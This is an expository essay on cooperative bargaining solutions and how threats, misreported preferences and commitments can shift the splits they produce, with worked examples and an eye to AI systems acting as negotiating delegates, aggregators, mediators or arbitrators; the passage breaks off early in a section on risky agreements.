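# Bargaining rules that reward intransigence, and what they mean for AI mediators

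## The bargaining problem, four ways to settle it, and the roles an AI can play

A bargaining problem arises when people can all gain from an agreement but want different agreements. A buyer and a seller may both prefer a sale to no sale and still disagree about the price. Employers and unions, separating couples and neighbouring governments face similar problems. Economists have treated these problems mathematically since 1950, when John Nash proposed a formula for the outcome, and there are now several competing rules for dividing the gains. Under many of these rules, a party can get more by threatening, exaggerating or refusing to move. This matters in a new way now that software can haggle or decide the split.

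### One hundred dollars

Suppose Ana and Ben can share $100 if they agree on how to divide it. If they do not agree, both get nothing. Assume for now that each cares only about their own money and values each additional dollar as much as the last, so that dollars can stand for payoffs.

Ana's payoff is x₁ and Ben's is x₂. The feasible set, S, contains every pair of payoffs they could reach by agreement. Here, that means every pair in which neither number is negative and the two add up to $100 or less, including wasteful deals such as $30 each. The disagreement point, d, is what they get if they don't reach an agreement, so d = (0, 0). Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that every agreement needs both parties, but either of them can bring about disagreement alone by saying no.

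The ideal point, a, gives the most each party could get while the other still gets at least the disagreement payoff. Ana and Ben could each get at most $100, so the ideal point is (100, 100). No agreement can reach it, because that would require $200, but two of the rules below use it as a reference point.

Outside this example, payoffs are usually utilities, numbers that represent a person's preferences, including preferences between gambles. The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Gambles also fill out the feasible set. A couple who cannot choose between the park and the cinema can toss a coin, which gives each of them the average of their payoffs from the two outings. Theorists therefore usually assume that the feasible set is convex, meaning that its outer edge has no dents.

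### Four rules for the split

The Nash solution is the feasible agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point:

maximise (x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂), with neither party below its disagreement payoff.

For Ana and Ben an even split gives 50 × 50 = 2,500, while 60/40 gives 2,400 and 90/10 only 900. Multiplying payoffs is not an obvious thing to do, and Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, did not start from the product. He started from axioms, properties that a solution ought to have, and showed that only one rule has them all. In the usual modern statement there are four:

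- Pareto optimality: no other feasible agreement would make one party better off without making the other worse off.
- Symmetry: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they get equal payoffs.
- Scale invariance: a change in the zero or the unit of someone's utility scale does not change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would settle on some agreement, and other options then disappear, they still settle on it.

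The proof starts by choosing utility scales so that d is (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible pair can then add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that gave it a small enough positive chance, and (1, 1) otherwise, would have a product above 1, but (1, 1) has the largest product. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger symmetric set whose outer edge is the line x₁ + x₂ = 2. In the larger set, symmetry and Pareto optimality leave only (1, 1). By the fourth axiom, removing the extra options leaves (1, 1) as the solution.

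Nash illustrates his solution with a barter between Bill and Jack, who each have a handful of small possessions. Under the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. The two utility scales have no common unit, so these gains don't show that Bill did more than twice as well as Jack.

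The fourth axiom has always been the contentious one. Suppose two parties have a disagreement point of (0, 0) and an efficient frontier (the outer edge of the feasible set) that runs in straight lines from (0, 100) to (75, 75) and then to (100, 0). The Nash solution is (75, 75). Now suppose better options change the frontier to a single line from (0, 100) to (100, 70). For any positive payoff to the first party, the second can now get more than before. Yet the Nash solution moves to (100, 70), which gives the second party 5 less.

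Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, put forward a different set of four axioms, which again pick out a single rule. They kept the first three and replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with individual monotonicity: if the feasible set grows while one party's ideal payoff stays the same, the other party must not end up worse off. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the efficient agreement at which each party gets the same fraction of its greatest possible gain:

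(x₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) = (x₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂).

In the example just given, it also starts at (75, 75), but the new options move it to about (77, 77), so both parties benefit.

The other two rules are simpler to state. The egalitarian solution is the efficient agreement at which the parties' gains over the disagreement point are equal, x₁ − d₁ = x₂ − d₂. The equal-sacrifice solution is the efficient agreement at which each falls equally far short of its ideal payoff, a₁ − x₁ = a₂ − x₂. Many economists call this second rule the equal-loss solution. (Ritz (1985), in *An Equal Sacrifice Solution to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, gave the name "equal sacrifice" to another rule, which compares areas of the feasible set.)

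The simple rules of equal gains and equal sacrifices make sense only if one person's utility can be compared with another's, as Rachmilevitch (2012) explains in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions need no such comparison.

Even people who accept the comparison can disagree about what it implies. Nalebuff (2019), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, describes a negotiation between his own company and a partner 2,000 times its size, over how to divide savings of $5 million. The partner asked for 80 per cent. Money meant so little to a firm that large, it argued, that it needed $4 million to feel the benefit the smaller firm would get from $1 million. Nalebuff's side replied that if money meant so little to the partner, giving up $4 million would hardly hurt. The partner was appealing to equal gains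 and Nalebuff to equal sacrifices, and the same fact about the partner's wealth supported both. (In the end the larger company bought the smaller one.)

Nalebuff also gives an example in which the rules produce different results. Abe and Bea are dividing one serving of broccoli. Bea would like all of it, but Abe is full after two thirds, and without an agreement neither gets any. The table applies the four formulas to this case and to the $100, assuming a mouthful is worth the same to both people.

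| Solution | Condition | $100 (Ana / Ben) | Broccoli (Abe / Bea) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | largest product of gains | $50 / $50 | 1/2 / 1/2 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | equal fractions of greatest possible gain | $50 / $50 | 2/5 / 3/5 |
| Egalitarian | equal gains | $50 / $50 | 1/2 / 1/2 |
| Equal-sacrifice | equal shortfalls from the ideal | $50 / $50 | 1/3 / 2/3 |

Abe's small appetite doesn't change the Nash or egalitarian solution, because half a serving each is still available and neither formula uses the ideal point. The other two solutions give him a smaller share because his ideal payoff is lower.

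The rules all divide the $100 the same way. Swapping Ana and Ben leaves the problem unchanged, so any rule that wastes nothing and treats the parties alike has to give each of them $50. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, note the same agreement among the Kalai-Smorodinsky, egalitarian and equal-sacrifice solutions whenever the parties' positions are completely symmetric. That makes 50/50 a convenient baseline. If Ana gets $60 in some variant of the example, something in that variant favours her.

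### Prediction, recommendation or code

A formula of this kind can serve different purposes. Nash meant his to predict what two rational bargainers should expect from their situation. Later theorists have tried to back up such predictions by describing a negotiation move by move and working out where it ends. *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) analyses one such procedure. Both negotiators first state a claim. Each then commits to a probability of letting the talks collapse if the other insists on an ultimatum. Whoever names the lower probability proposes a compromise. The other accepts it or insists on the original claim, in which case the talks fail with the probability that the proposer named. Rational play leads to the Nash solution if the rules forbid revising claims, and to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if they allow unlimited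 revision.

There are also less formal reasons to expect an even split. The economist Rasmusen argues that whoever has the bigger share loses more if talks break down, and so has less reason to be tough. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, asks instead which outcomes a society could most easily sustain as a norm. The answer can be the Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution or an equal split of the money, depending on what it costs people to impose a deviation from the norm.

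The same formula can also be read as a recommendation, much like the advice of an impartial arbitrator. The axioms are then standards of fairness rather than facts about behaviour, and the formula succeeds if people who accept the axioms find the result a good compromise. Kıbrıs observes that different applications may call for different axioms.

Finally, the formula can be written as a program that takes in a description of the feasible set and the disagreement point and outputs the settlement. Incentives matter most in this case. A good prediction should allow for bluffing, and a bad one is wrong but doesn't set the outcome. People who get a recommendation can ask whether it rests on a bluff, and turn it down. But a program that applies the formula gives a different settlement whenever its inputs change, and the people who supply those inputs are usually the ones who stand to gain. Ritz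 wrote in 1985 that once bargainers have adopted a rule, they may try to manipulate the feasible set, and he thought this was true of every accepted rule.

Nash deliberately left the problem out of his model. He assumed that neither party could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, that each fully knew the other's preferences, and that they were equally skilled. These idealisations are reasonable for a first theory, but someone writing software for real disputes cannot count on any of them.

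### Three forms of intransigence

From here on, intransigence means seeking a larger share by threatening, misreporting preferences or refusing to move from a demand. It does not include honest disagreement. If Ana turns down $50 because she has something better to do with her afternoon, she is giving Ben accurate information about the problem. The three tactics affect different parts of the problem, so a remedy for one may not work against another.

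A threat makes disagreement worse for the other side. Ana might tell Ben that unless he accepts her terms she will scratch his car, which would cost him $40 to repair. If he believes her, the disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (0, −40), and this can change the split. Real threats often take resources to prepare. Anbarci and colleagues study a model in which two parties dispute a piece of land and spend resources on "guns", which improve their chances in a fight but leave less for production. They suggest the model could also describe litigation, with legal spending in place of guns.

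Misreporting changes the description of the bargaining problem but not the problem itself. Ben might say that any sum below $60 is useless to him because he needs exactly that much for a train ticket home, when he already has the ticket. A rule that relies on Ben's account of his preferences would then use a false feasible set.

The third tactic is commitment, a step that makes it damaging or impossible to retreat from a demand or threat. Ana could sign a contract to pay her brother $500 if she ever accepts less than $70. She has not lied, and Ben is no worse off than before if the talks fail. But she would now rather walk away with nothing than take $69, and if Ben knows this in time, her commitment can get her a larger share. Commitments also arise without such a scheme. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn mention negotiators whose principals, the people they act for, limit in advance how far the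 negotiators may retreat from an opening claim.

An official who could read minds would catch Ben's lie about the train ticket but would find that Ana meant everything she said about the car and the contract.

### Four roles for an AI

An AI system can play any of four roles in a bargaining problem, which differ in whom it acts for and how much power it has over the outcome.

A delegate negotiates for one party. For example, an assistant might haggle by message over a used bicycle for a buyer who has told it not to pay more than $200. The delegate may threaten, bluff or refuse to move, or it may face someone else who does. Its instructions can themselves be a commitment, like the limits a human principal sets for a negotiator.

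An aggregator computes a collective choice from several people's reported preferences. For example, five friends might each rate a list of restaurants and let an app choose where they eat. The friends don't need to negotiate, but they have an obvious temptation to misreport their preferences. Someone who mildly prefers noodles can give every restaurant that doesn't serve them a zero.

A mediator carries messages and proposes terms but cannot impose them. For example, two separating parents might each tell a chatbot what they want for the school holidays, and the chatbot would then suggest a calendar that either parent can refuse. Either parent can therefore fall back on the disagreement point at any point in the process, or hold out for a better proposal.

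An arbitrator makes a decision that binds the parties. For example, an online marketplace could use an AI system to decide whether a buyer gets a refund for a damaged lamp, under terms that the buyer and seller both accepted when they signed up. Neither can veto the decision, so stubbornness matters only if it affects what the arbitrator decides.

One product can play more than one of these roles. If the marketplace's system first suggests a partial refund and rules on the case only if the buyer or seller refuses, it acts as a mediator and then as an arbitrator. A buyer who expects the ruling to fall halfway between the two sides' positions has a reason to refuse the suggestion and ask for more.

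## How threats and fallback positions shift the settlement

If Ben believes Ana's threat to scratch his car, the disagreement point is (0, −40) instead of (0, 0). They still have only the $100 to divide, and neither can agree to a share below zero. Yet three of the four rules now give Ana more than half of the money.

### The $40 threat

The Nash solution maximises x₁(x₂ + 40). If Ana and Ben split the full $100, x₂ = 100 − x₁ and the product becomes x₁(140 − x₁), which is largest when x₁ = 70. Ana gets $70 and Ben gets $30. The egalitarian solution requires x₁ = x₂ + 40, which also gives 70/30. Both people are $70 better off than they would be without a deal, but $40 of Ben's gain comes from avoiding damage that Ana would otherwise have done.

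The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves less. The ideal point is still (100, 100), because Ana cannot take more than the whole $100 however bad Ben's fallback is. Ben's greatest possible gain is now $140, from −$40 to $100, while Ana's is still $100. Giving each the same fraction of their greatest possible gain means x₁/100 = (x₂ + 40)/140, so Ana gets about $58 and Ben about $42. The equal-sacrifice solution depends only on the ideal point, so it still gives 50/50.

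If Ben can pay Ana out of his savings as part of a deal, he would be no worse off accepting a loss of up to $40 than having his car scratched. Ana's ideal payoff therefore rises to $140, while Ben's is still $100. Each can now gain at most $140 compared with no deal, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution becomes 70/30. The equal-sacrifice solution does too, because each then falls $70 short of their ideal payoff.

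| Solution | Neither share below zero (Ana / Ben) | Side payments allowed (Ana / Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | $70 / $30 | $70 / $30 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | about $58 / $42 | $70 / $30 |
| Egalitarian | $70 / $30 | $70 / $30 |
| Equal-sacrifice | $50 / $50 | $70 / $30 |

Ben never uses his savings in any of these settlements, but under the equal-sacrifice solution he loses $20 just because he could use them. Anyone who picks that rule to protect people from threats therefore has to consider what else the parties could offer.

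When money can move freely between the parties, all four rules reduce to one formula. With M dollars to share, the first party gets

x₁ = (M + d₁ − d₂)/2.

A dollar added to your own disagreement payoff is worth 50 cents to you, and so is a dollar taken from the other party's. A threat can therefore raise your share even if carrying it out would cost you money. If scratching the car would also earn Ana a $10 fine, the disagreement point is (−10, −40) and she still gets $65. Her threat raises her share as long as carrying it out would hurt Ben more than it would hurt her.

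### Better fallbacks

The same arithmetic also rewards people who have done nothing unpleasant. Suppose Ana's aunt will give her $40 if the talks fail. The disagreement point is then (40, 0), and the formula again gives Ana $70.

A bargaining rule satisfies disagreement point monotonicity if a party never ends up with less when its disagreement payoff rises and nothing else changes. William Thomson proved in 1987 that the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all have this property, according to Bossert's *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (1994). The equal-sacrifice solution moves in the same direction when there are two parties, because raising Ana's disagreement payoff can lower Ben's ideal payoff but not her own. With two parties and no waste, whatever one gains the other loses, so under a rule with this property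 Ana never gets less by making disagreement worse for Ben, and she usually gets more.

Under the Nash solution, a better disagreement payoff usually raises a party's final payoff, but not always. Rachmilevitch (2010), in *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution*, uses a stricter version of the property, under which any improvement in a party's disagreement payoff must raise its final payoff. The egalitarian solution satisfies this version, but the Nash solution doesn't. Take the previous section's efficient frontier, which runs in straight lines from (0, 100) to (75, 75) and then to (100, 0). When the disagreement point is (0, 0), all the rules select the corner at (75, 75). If the first party's disagreement payoff rises to 30, the egalitarian solution moves to (82.5, 52.5) and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to (79, 63), but the Nash solution stays at (75, 75). Beyond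 the corner, each extra unit for the first party takes three from the second, which would lower the product that the Nash solution maximizes. A modest threat can therefore leave the Nash settlement unchanged if the frontier bends sharply in the right place. Along a straight frontier, as when the parties are dividing money, any improvement in a party's fallback raises its payoff.

With three or more parties, Bossert notes that improving one party's fallback, or disagreement payoff, can also help another party under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. This cannot happen under the egalitarian solution, where Bossert proves that when one party's disagreement payoff improves, the other parties all lose the same amount.

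### Choosing a threat

If a fallback is worth money, people will choose it with the settlement in mind. Nash (1953) extended his theory to situations in which threats matter in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) describes his model as a two-stage game. In the first stage, each player independently chooses a threat, and the payoffs from carrying out both threats become the disagreement point. In the second stage, the players get the Nash solution for that disagreement point. They know this from the start, so they choose their threats for the effect on the settlement.

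Suppose Ana would have to pay the $10 fine if she carried out her threat. Suppose also that Ben can threaten to wreck Ana's bicycle, which would cost her $50 and him a $20 fine.

| Threats chosen | Disagreement point | Settlement (Ana / Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | $50 / $50 |
| Ana only | (−10, −40) | $65 / $35 |
| Ben only | (−50, −20) | $35 / $65 |
| Both | (−60, −60) | $50 / $50 |

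Ana and Ben each get $15 more by threatening, whatever the other does. In equilibrium both threaten and split the money evenly, just as they would if neither could make a threat. But if the talks broke down, they would now lose $120 in damage and fines, on top of the $100 they would fail to collect.

Abreu and Pearce explain that the threat stage is strictly competitive because the final settlement is always efficient, so a better settlement for one player is a worse one for the other. Nash showed that such a game has a single pair of equilibrium payoffs, even if several pairs of threats lead to it. His theory therefore makes a definite prediction, but only if the players would carry out their threats when talks fail. Once Ben has walked away, Ana has no reason to scratch his car and pay a $10 fine. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce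 accept that enforcing threats is a problem in Nash's original setting, but they find it much less troublesome when the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts.

In a 2007 model, the players affect each other's payoffs in every period until they sign an agreement, as two countries do when they set tariffs while negotiating a trade treaty. There is also a tiny chance that either player is an obstinate type, who never accepts less than a fixed demand. Each player can then secure almost exactly the payoff from Nash's threat game by demanding it in every period and carrying out the threat Nash recommends until the other player agrees. As in Nash's model, a good threat hurts the opponent without doing too much harm to the player who makes it.

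Without obstinate types, the prediction is much less precise. Houba and Wen (2007), in *Extreme Equilibria in a General Negotiation Model*, study players who take turns making offers and can harm each other between offers, like a union that decides whether to strike while contract talks continue. Such games generally have many equilibria, and in some the parties agree late or never, even though each knows everything about the other's position. So it isn't safe to assume that threats only change how the parties split the money and are never carried out.

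### Hot-dog vendors and a $1,000 weapon

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, show that when players can make binding agreements and pay each other, all the major bargaining and arbitration solutions give the same payoffs. They call these payoffs the value of the game, often known as the cooperative-competitive, or CoCo, value because they compute it by splitting the game into a cooperative part and a competitive part.

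Their example has two hot-dog vendors who choose each day between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. The first vendor makes $3 a customer and the second makes $1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. Without an agreement, both go to the beach, where the first vendor earns $300 and the second earns $100. Their combined earnings would rise from $400 to $680 if the first vendor had the beach alone, earning $600, and the second went to the airport, earning $80.

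In the cooperative part of the game, each vendor gets the average of the two original payoffs. Both want this to be as large as possible, and the most they can get is $340 each, half of the $680. In the competitive part, the first vendor gets half the difference between its original payoff and the second's, and the second vendor loses the same amount, so their interests are opposed. The first vendor does best at the beach whatever the second does, and the second can limit the difference by going there too, so this part is worth (300 − 100)/2 = $100 to the first vendor. In total, the first vendor gets 340 + 100 = $440 and the second gets 340 − 100 = $240. To reach these payoffs, the first vendor takes the beach and pays the second $160 to work at the airport.

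This seems a reasonable deal. If it fell through, both vendors would go to the beach anyway, so neither threatens to act out of spite. But in the competitive part, reducing the other player's payoff by a dollar helps you as much as increasing your own by a dollar. Suppose Ana can destroy $1,000 of Ben's property at no cost to herself, and they have no other business together. Their highest possible joint payoff is zero, so the cooperative part is worth zero. The competitive part is worth (0 − (−1,000))/2 = $500 to Ana. Under the CoCo value, Ben pays her $500 and his property stays intact. If she could destroy twice as much, he would owe her $1,000.

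Kalai and Kalai prove that only this value satisfies five axioms. The axiom that lets Ana profit from her weapon is monotonicity in strategies: a player who gets an additional option must not end up with a lower value. A variant of the example shows how this works. A device will destroy Ben's $1,000 of property whatever Ana does, unless Ben presses a button that stops it and transfers $500 to her. The possible outcomes are (0, −1,000) and (500, −500), and in both Ana finishes $1,000 ahead of Ben. Two other axioms, about fixed differences between the players' payoffs, require the value to keep this $1,000 difference. Pareto optimality requires the total to be zero. Only (500, −500) meets both requirements.

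Now Ana gets a switch that turns the device off for free. By monotonicity in strategies, this extra option cannot reduce her value, so she must still get at least $500. Their maximum combined payoff is still zero, so Ben must lose at least $500. Finally, Ben's button is removed. By the same axiom, having fewer options cannot help him. This leaves the original situation, in which Ana decides whether to destroy the property, and Ben still has to pay her at least $500.

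The step that adds the switch is doubtful. Ben might sensibly pay $500 to escape a device that nobody can control. Once Ana can turn it off for free, he can tell her to do that instead, so her new option should arguably reduce what he pays. Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that extra options can hurt a player in ordinary games without binding agreements. They defend the axiom as a principle for an arbitrator, who should reward people for revealing more options, or at least not punish them, because this maximises the total. That is a good reason to protect a vendor who reveals a third place to sell hot dogs, but it doesn't apply to an option whose only use is to destroy something, because such an option never increases the total.

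The problem persists in larger groups. *Cooperative Strategic Games* extends this kind of value to any number of players by considering a contest between each possible group and everyone outside it. A group has an "effective threat" if it can guarantee that its members' total payoff exceeds that of the others. Under one of the axioms, everyone gets the same amount if no group has an effective threat. Payoffs can therefore be unequal only if some group has one, whether by producing more or by doing more harm.

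### Investing in guns

So far, the parties have used no resources to acquire their threats, and the threats have harmed only the fairness of the split. In the land dispute that Anbarci and colleagues model, threats use up resources before the bargaining starts. Each party has a claim to the disputed land, some secure land, and a stock of labour that it divides between making guns and producing butter. The parties first choose how many guns to make and cannot undo that choice. They then either fight, with the winner taking all the disputed land, or divide it by a rule that both knew in advance.

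Each additional acre adds less butter than the last, so half the land for certain is better than an even chance of all or nothing. The parties therefore always prefer some division to a fight. But the expected result of a fight is their disagreement point, the fallback if they fail to agree, so guns can still affect the division.

Anbarci and colleagues compare the egalitarian, Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal-sacrifice solutions. When the parties start with equal resources, they make the most guns under the egalitarian solution, fewer under Kalai-Smorodinsky and the fewest under equal sacrifice. Each party gets half the land under all three rules, so the guns cancel out, and making them only takes labour away from butter. Both parties are therefore best off under equal sacrifice, followed by Kalai-Smorodinsky and then the egalitarian solution. Such a ranking is unusual in bargaining theory, because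 when the amount to divide is fixed, a rule that is better for one side must be worse for the other.

An extra gun requires giving up the same amount of butter under every rule, so the ranking of the rules depends on how much land the gun wins. It wins the most under the egalitarian solution, because it raises its owner's expected payoff from fighting and lowers the opponent's, and the division depends directly on both. Under the equal-sacrifice solution, the payoffs from fighting affect the division only through the ideal payoffs. A party's ideal payoff is what it would have if the opponent got the smallest share she would accept instead of fighting. An extra gun reduces that share, but someone who already holds nearly all the land gets little butter from another acre, so the ideal payoff changes less than the payoffs from fighting. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution depends on both the payoffs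 from fighting and the ideal payoffs, and the amount of land a gun wins under it is a weighted average of the amounts under the other two rules.

Suppose Ana and Ben, who are dividing $100, can each buy the power to do h dollars of damage to the other for h²/80 dollars, so $20 of damage costs $5 and $40 costs $20. Shares cannot fall below zero. Under the egalitarian solution, each extra dollar of threatened damage raises the buyer's share by 50 cents, so both buy power until the next dollar of damage costs 50 cents, which happens at $20. They then split the $100 evenly and keep $45 each after paying for the threats. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, they stop at about $9 of damage and keep about $49 each. Under the equal-sacrifice solution, threats don't raise their shares, so they buy none and keep $50 each. If side payments were possible, all three rules would reward damage equally.

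In this simplified version, the Nash solution gives the same result as the egalitarian solution. Anbarci and colleagues left the Nash solution out of their proof because it was hard to compare with the others analytically. In their simulations, which have a curved frontier, it behaved more like the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

The proof of this ranking assumes that each rule leads to a single equilibrium in which the two parties behave alike. When the parties differed in resources or technology, the researchers had to rely on numerical examples. In these, the equal-sacrifice solution was still best for both sides if the parties were similar enough or the disputed land was important enough. With large differences or low stakes, the parties sometimes preferred different rules, because unequal parties' shares depend on the rule and one side's larger share can outweigh the saving on guns. This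 happened only when the differences were substantial, and neither of the other two rules was ever best for both sides.

Anbarci and colleagues suggest that this gives norms against threats a practical purpose. Diplomats and strike negotiators often declare that threats are unacceptable while their own side prepares for a fight. If such declarations, however hypocritical they look, help maintain a custom of giving threats little weight, everyone may spend less on preparing them. The argument is theoretical, and it requires both sides to stick to the rule after they have armed, when a heavily armed party with a disappointing share might want to renegotiate it.

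### Baseline or floor

In all these calculations, the fallback is a baseline that the rule subtracts from each party's payoff before dividing what is left. A fallback can also serve as a floor, which affects the settlement only if a party would otherwise get less. Ray and Vohra (2024) set out both versions in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*.

Suppose a neighbour will pay Ana $30 to mow a lawn, but only if she abandons the talks with Ben now. While she and Ben talk, neither earns anything. The $30 is an outside option, something a party can take only by leaving the talks. If it counts as her baseline, the Nash solution maximises (x₁ − 30)x₂ and gives her $65 and Ben $35. If it counts only as a floor, the solution maximises x₁x₂ with x₁ at least 30. The product is still largest at 50/50, which meets that condition, so the outside option doesn't affect the split.

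Ray and Vohra quote the case that Binmore, Shaked and Sutton made in 1989 for treating outside options as floors, a view often called the outside-option principle. Ana can use the mowing job as leverage only by threatening to leave and take it. If she is about to get $50, that threat isn't credible, because leaving would cost her $20. Only an outside option worth more than $50 should affect the result. If the neighbour offers $60, Ben has to match it to keep her in the talks, and the split is 60/40, whereas the baseline treatment would give her $80. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton supported their view with experiments and an analysis of players who take turns making offers.

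Ray and Vohra are more cautious about individual fallbacks. Their axioms allow either treatment, depending on whether the fallback is what a person gets when nobody has made any arrangement or what the person gets only by going off alone. Their conclusion about groups is firmer. Suppose three business partners are dividing a profit, and two of them could leave together and start their own firm. The axioms rule out any division that both of those partners could improve on by leaving, but they don't subtract what the two could earn together before dividing the rest.

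The distinction also helps to sort threats of harm. A strike reduces what both sides earn while the talks are stalled, so it is naturally part of the baseline. Scratching Ben's car after the talks have ended is more like a very poor outside option for Ana, because it would give her nothing and she would rather have $50. If it counts only as a floor, the $40 threat has no effect, because a 50/50 split already gives Ben far more than −$40. Ana would have to bind herself to carrying out the threat to get anything from it.

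Someone who writes a bargaining program has to choose one treatment or the other, and a vague question can hide the choice. If the question is "What will you get if you don't reach an agreement?", Ana can truthfully answer "$30". If the program then uses her answer as the disagreement payoff, she gets $15 more and Ben gets $15 less because of how the question was worded.

### The case for letting power count

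One response is to use a rule that ignores threats, and a later section describes rules designed to do this. The main objection is that people who can get more by fighting don't have to accept a settlement or keep to it.

In *Endogenous bargaining power*, Esteban and Sákovics develop the objection with a story about two siblings who inherit ten euros. If they go to court, costs such as lawyers' fees will take seven euros, leaving two for the sibling with the better lawyer and one for the other. Any agreement therefore has to give each sibling at least that much. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions start from these amounts and split the remaining seven euros equally, so the siblings get 5.5 and 4.5 euros.

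Esteban and Sákovics think this gives too little weight to power. In standard theory, the siblings' strength determines the disagreement point but has no further effect on how the rest is divided. But the siblings could also fight over the remaining seven euros, and the one with the better lawyer would have the advantage there too. Suppose that second fight would again get the stronger sibling two euros and the weaker sibling one. Both can then agree that the stronger should have at least four and the weaker at least two, which leaves four euros in dispute. Repeating the argument shrinks the disputed amount to nothing, and the final division is about 6.67 to 3.33, the same two-to-one ratio as in court. In this example, this solution rewards strength more than any of the others.

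The argument's first claim, that a party will refuse less than it could get by fighting, is hard to deny, but it only makes the conflict payoff a minimum. An even split of five euros each is much better for both siblings than going to court, so neither would have a reason to reject it and sue over the whole inheritance. The second claim, that the settlement reaches 6.67, also requires the siblings to settle in stages, treat each partial agreement as secure and still be prepared to fight over what is left. Esteban and Sákovics point out that even countries at war make such partial agreements, for example not to bomb civilian targets. The weaker sibling would still do well to insist on settling everything at once.

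There is more reason to take power into account when the parties cannot get away from each other. Esteban and Sákovics contrast neighbouring countries with a shopper in a bazaar, who can walk to the next stall if the price is too high. A country that signs a treaty still has its army and its neighbour, so it may reopen the dispute at any time if the treaty gives it less than it could expect from a conflict. An arbitrator who can bind the parties faces a similar problem earlier, because a party that expects to do better by fighting may never agree to arbitration.

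These considerations support a floor at the level each party could get without an agreement, but they do not justify paying Ana an extra $20 for threatening the car. A 50/50 settlement that ignores her threat gives her $50, which she would lose by carrying it out. If she instead had a good legal claim to the money and could expect $60 from a court after costs, she would turn down $50, even if the person proposing it gave no weight to threats.

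## How misreported preferences shift the settlement

If a program computes the settlement from reported preferences, Ben can get more than $50 by misreporting his, without threatening anyone. Under the egalitarian solution, if Ana and Ben both report one unit of utility per dollar, they get $50 each. If Ben instead reports half a unit per dollar, the program has to give him two dollars for each of Ana's to keep their gains equal, so he gets about $67. The equal-sacrifice solution rewards the opposite lie. If Ben reports two units per dollar, every dollar he gives up counts as two units of sacrifice, and he again gets about $67.

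The large company in Nalebuff's negotiation likewise argued that money meant little to it. That may have been true, but nobody can look up how much a dollar means to someone else.

This lie doesn't affect the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, because changing the unit of someone's utility scale doesn't change the result. But both still depend on the shape of each person's utility function, such as how much Ben values his second $50 compared with his first. When the parties are dividing a single sum of money, that shape represents their attitude to risk, which they can also lie about.

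### What caution costs

A risk-averse person prefers a certain sum to a gamble that pays the same amount on average, while a risk-neutral person values the two equally. Suppose Ana is risk neutral and Ben's utility is the square root of his money. If Ana gets a fraction x of the $100 and Ben gets the rest, we can write their utilities as x and √(1 − x). A coin toss for the whole $100 is worth a certain $50 to Ana but only a certain $25 to Ben.

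If both people report their preferences honestly, the Nash solution maximises x√(1 − x). This is equivalent to maximising x²(1 − x), whose derivative, 2x − 3x², is zero at the maximum, x = 2/3. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, both ideal payoffs are 1, so x = √(1 − x), which gives x ≈ 0.62. Ana gets about $67 under the Nash solution and $62 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, although both people want the money and neither has a better fallback.

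Ana gets the extra money because she is more willing to risk the talks collapsing. Suppose she and Ben are about to settle on $50 each, and either could hold out for one more dollar. Ana would accept a risk of collapse of up to about 2 per cent, while Ben would accept only about 1 per cent. The Nash solution shifts money towards the person who would accept the bigger risk until both would accept the same risk. This happens at $67 for Ana and $33 for Ben, where each would accept a risk of about 1.5 per cent for another dollar.

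Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that, under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, you do better if a more risk-averse person takes your opponent's place. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) shows that this result depends heavily on what "more risk-averse" means. The theorem requires the new opponent to be more cautious about every possible gamble, and the gambles that matter most are those that might end in breakdown or something nearly as bad. For any bargainer, Rausser and Simon can construct another who is more cautious about all the other gambles but still gets more against every opponent. So a program that asked Ben to choose between a certain $50 and a coin toss between $40 and $60 could easily draw the wrong conclusion about his bargaining position.

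The result is plausible as a prediction, since people who dread leaving with nothing tend to give way, but it is harder to defend as a recommendation. An arbitrator who followed it would give Ben $33 because he would suffer more than Ana from getting nothing.

### Deals that can leave someone worse off

The result also assumes that the agreement is safe. In *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, Roth and Rothblum (1982) showed that caution can help a bargainer when an agreement might leave someone worse off than no agreement.

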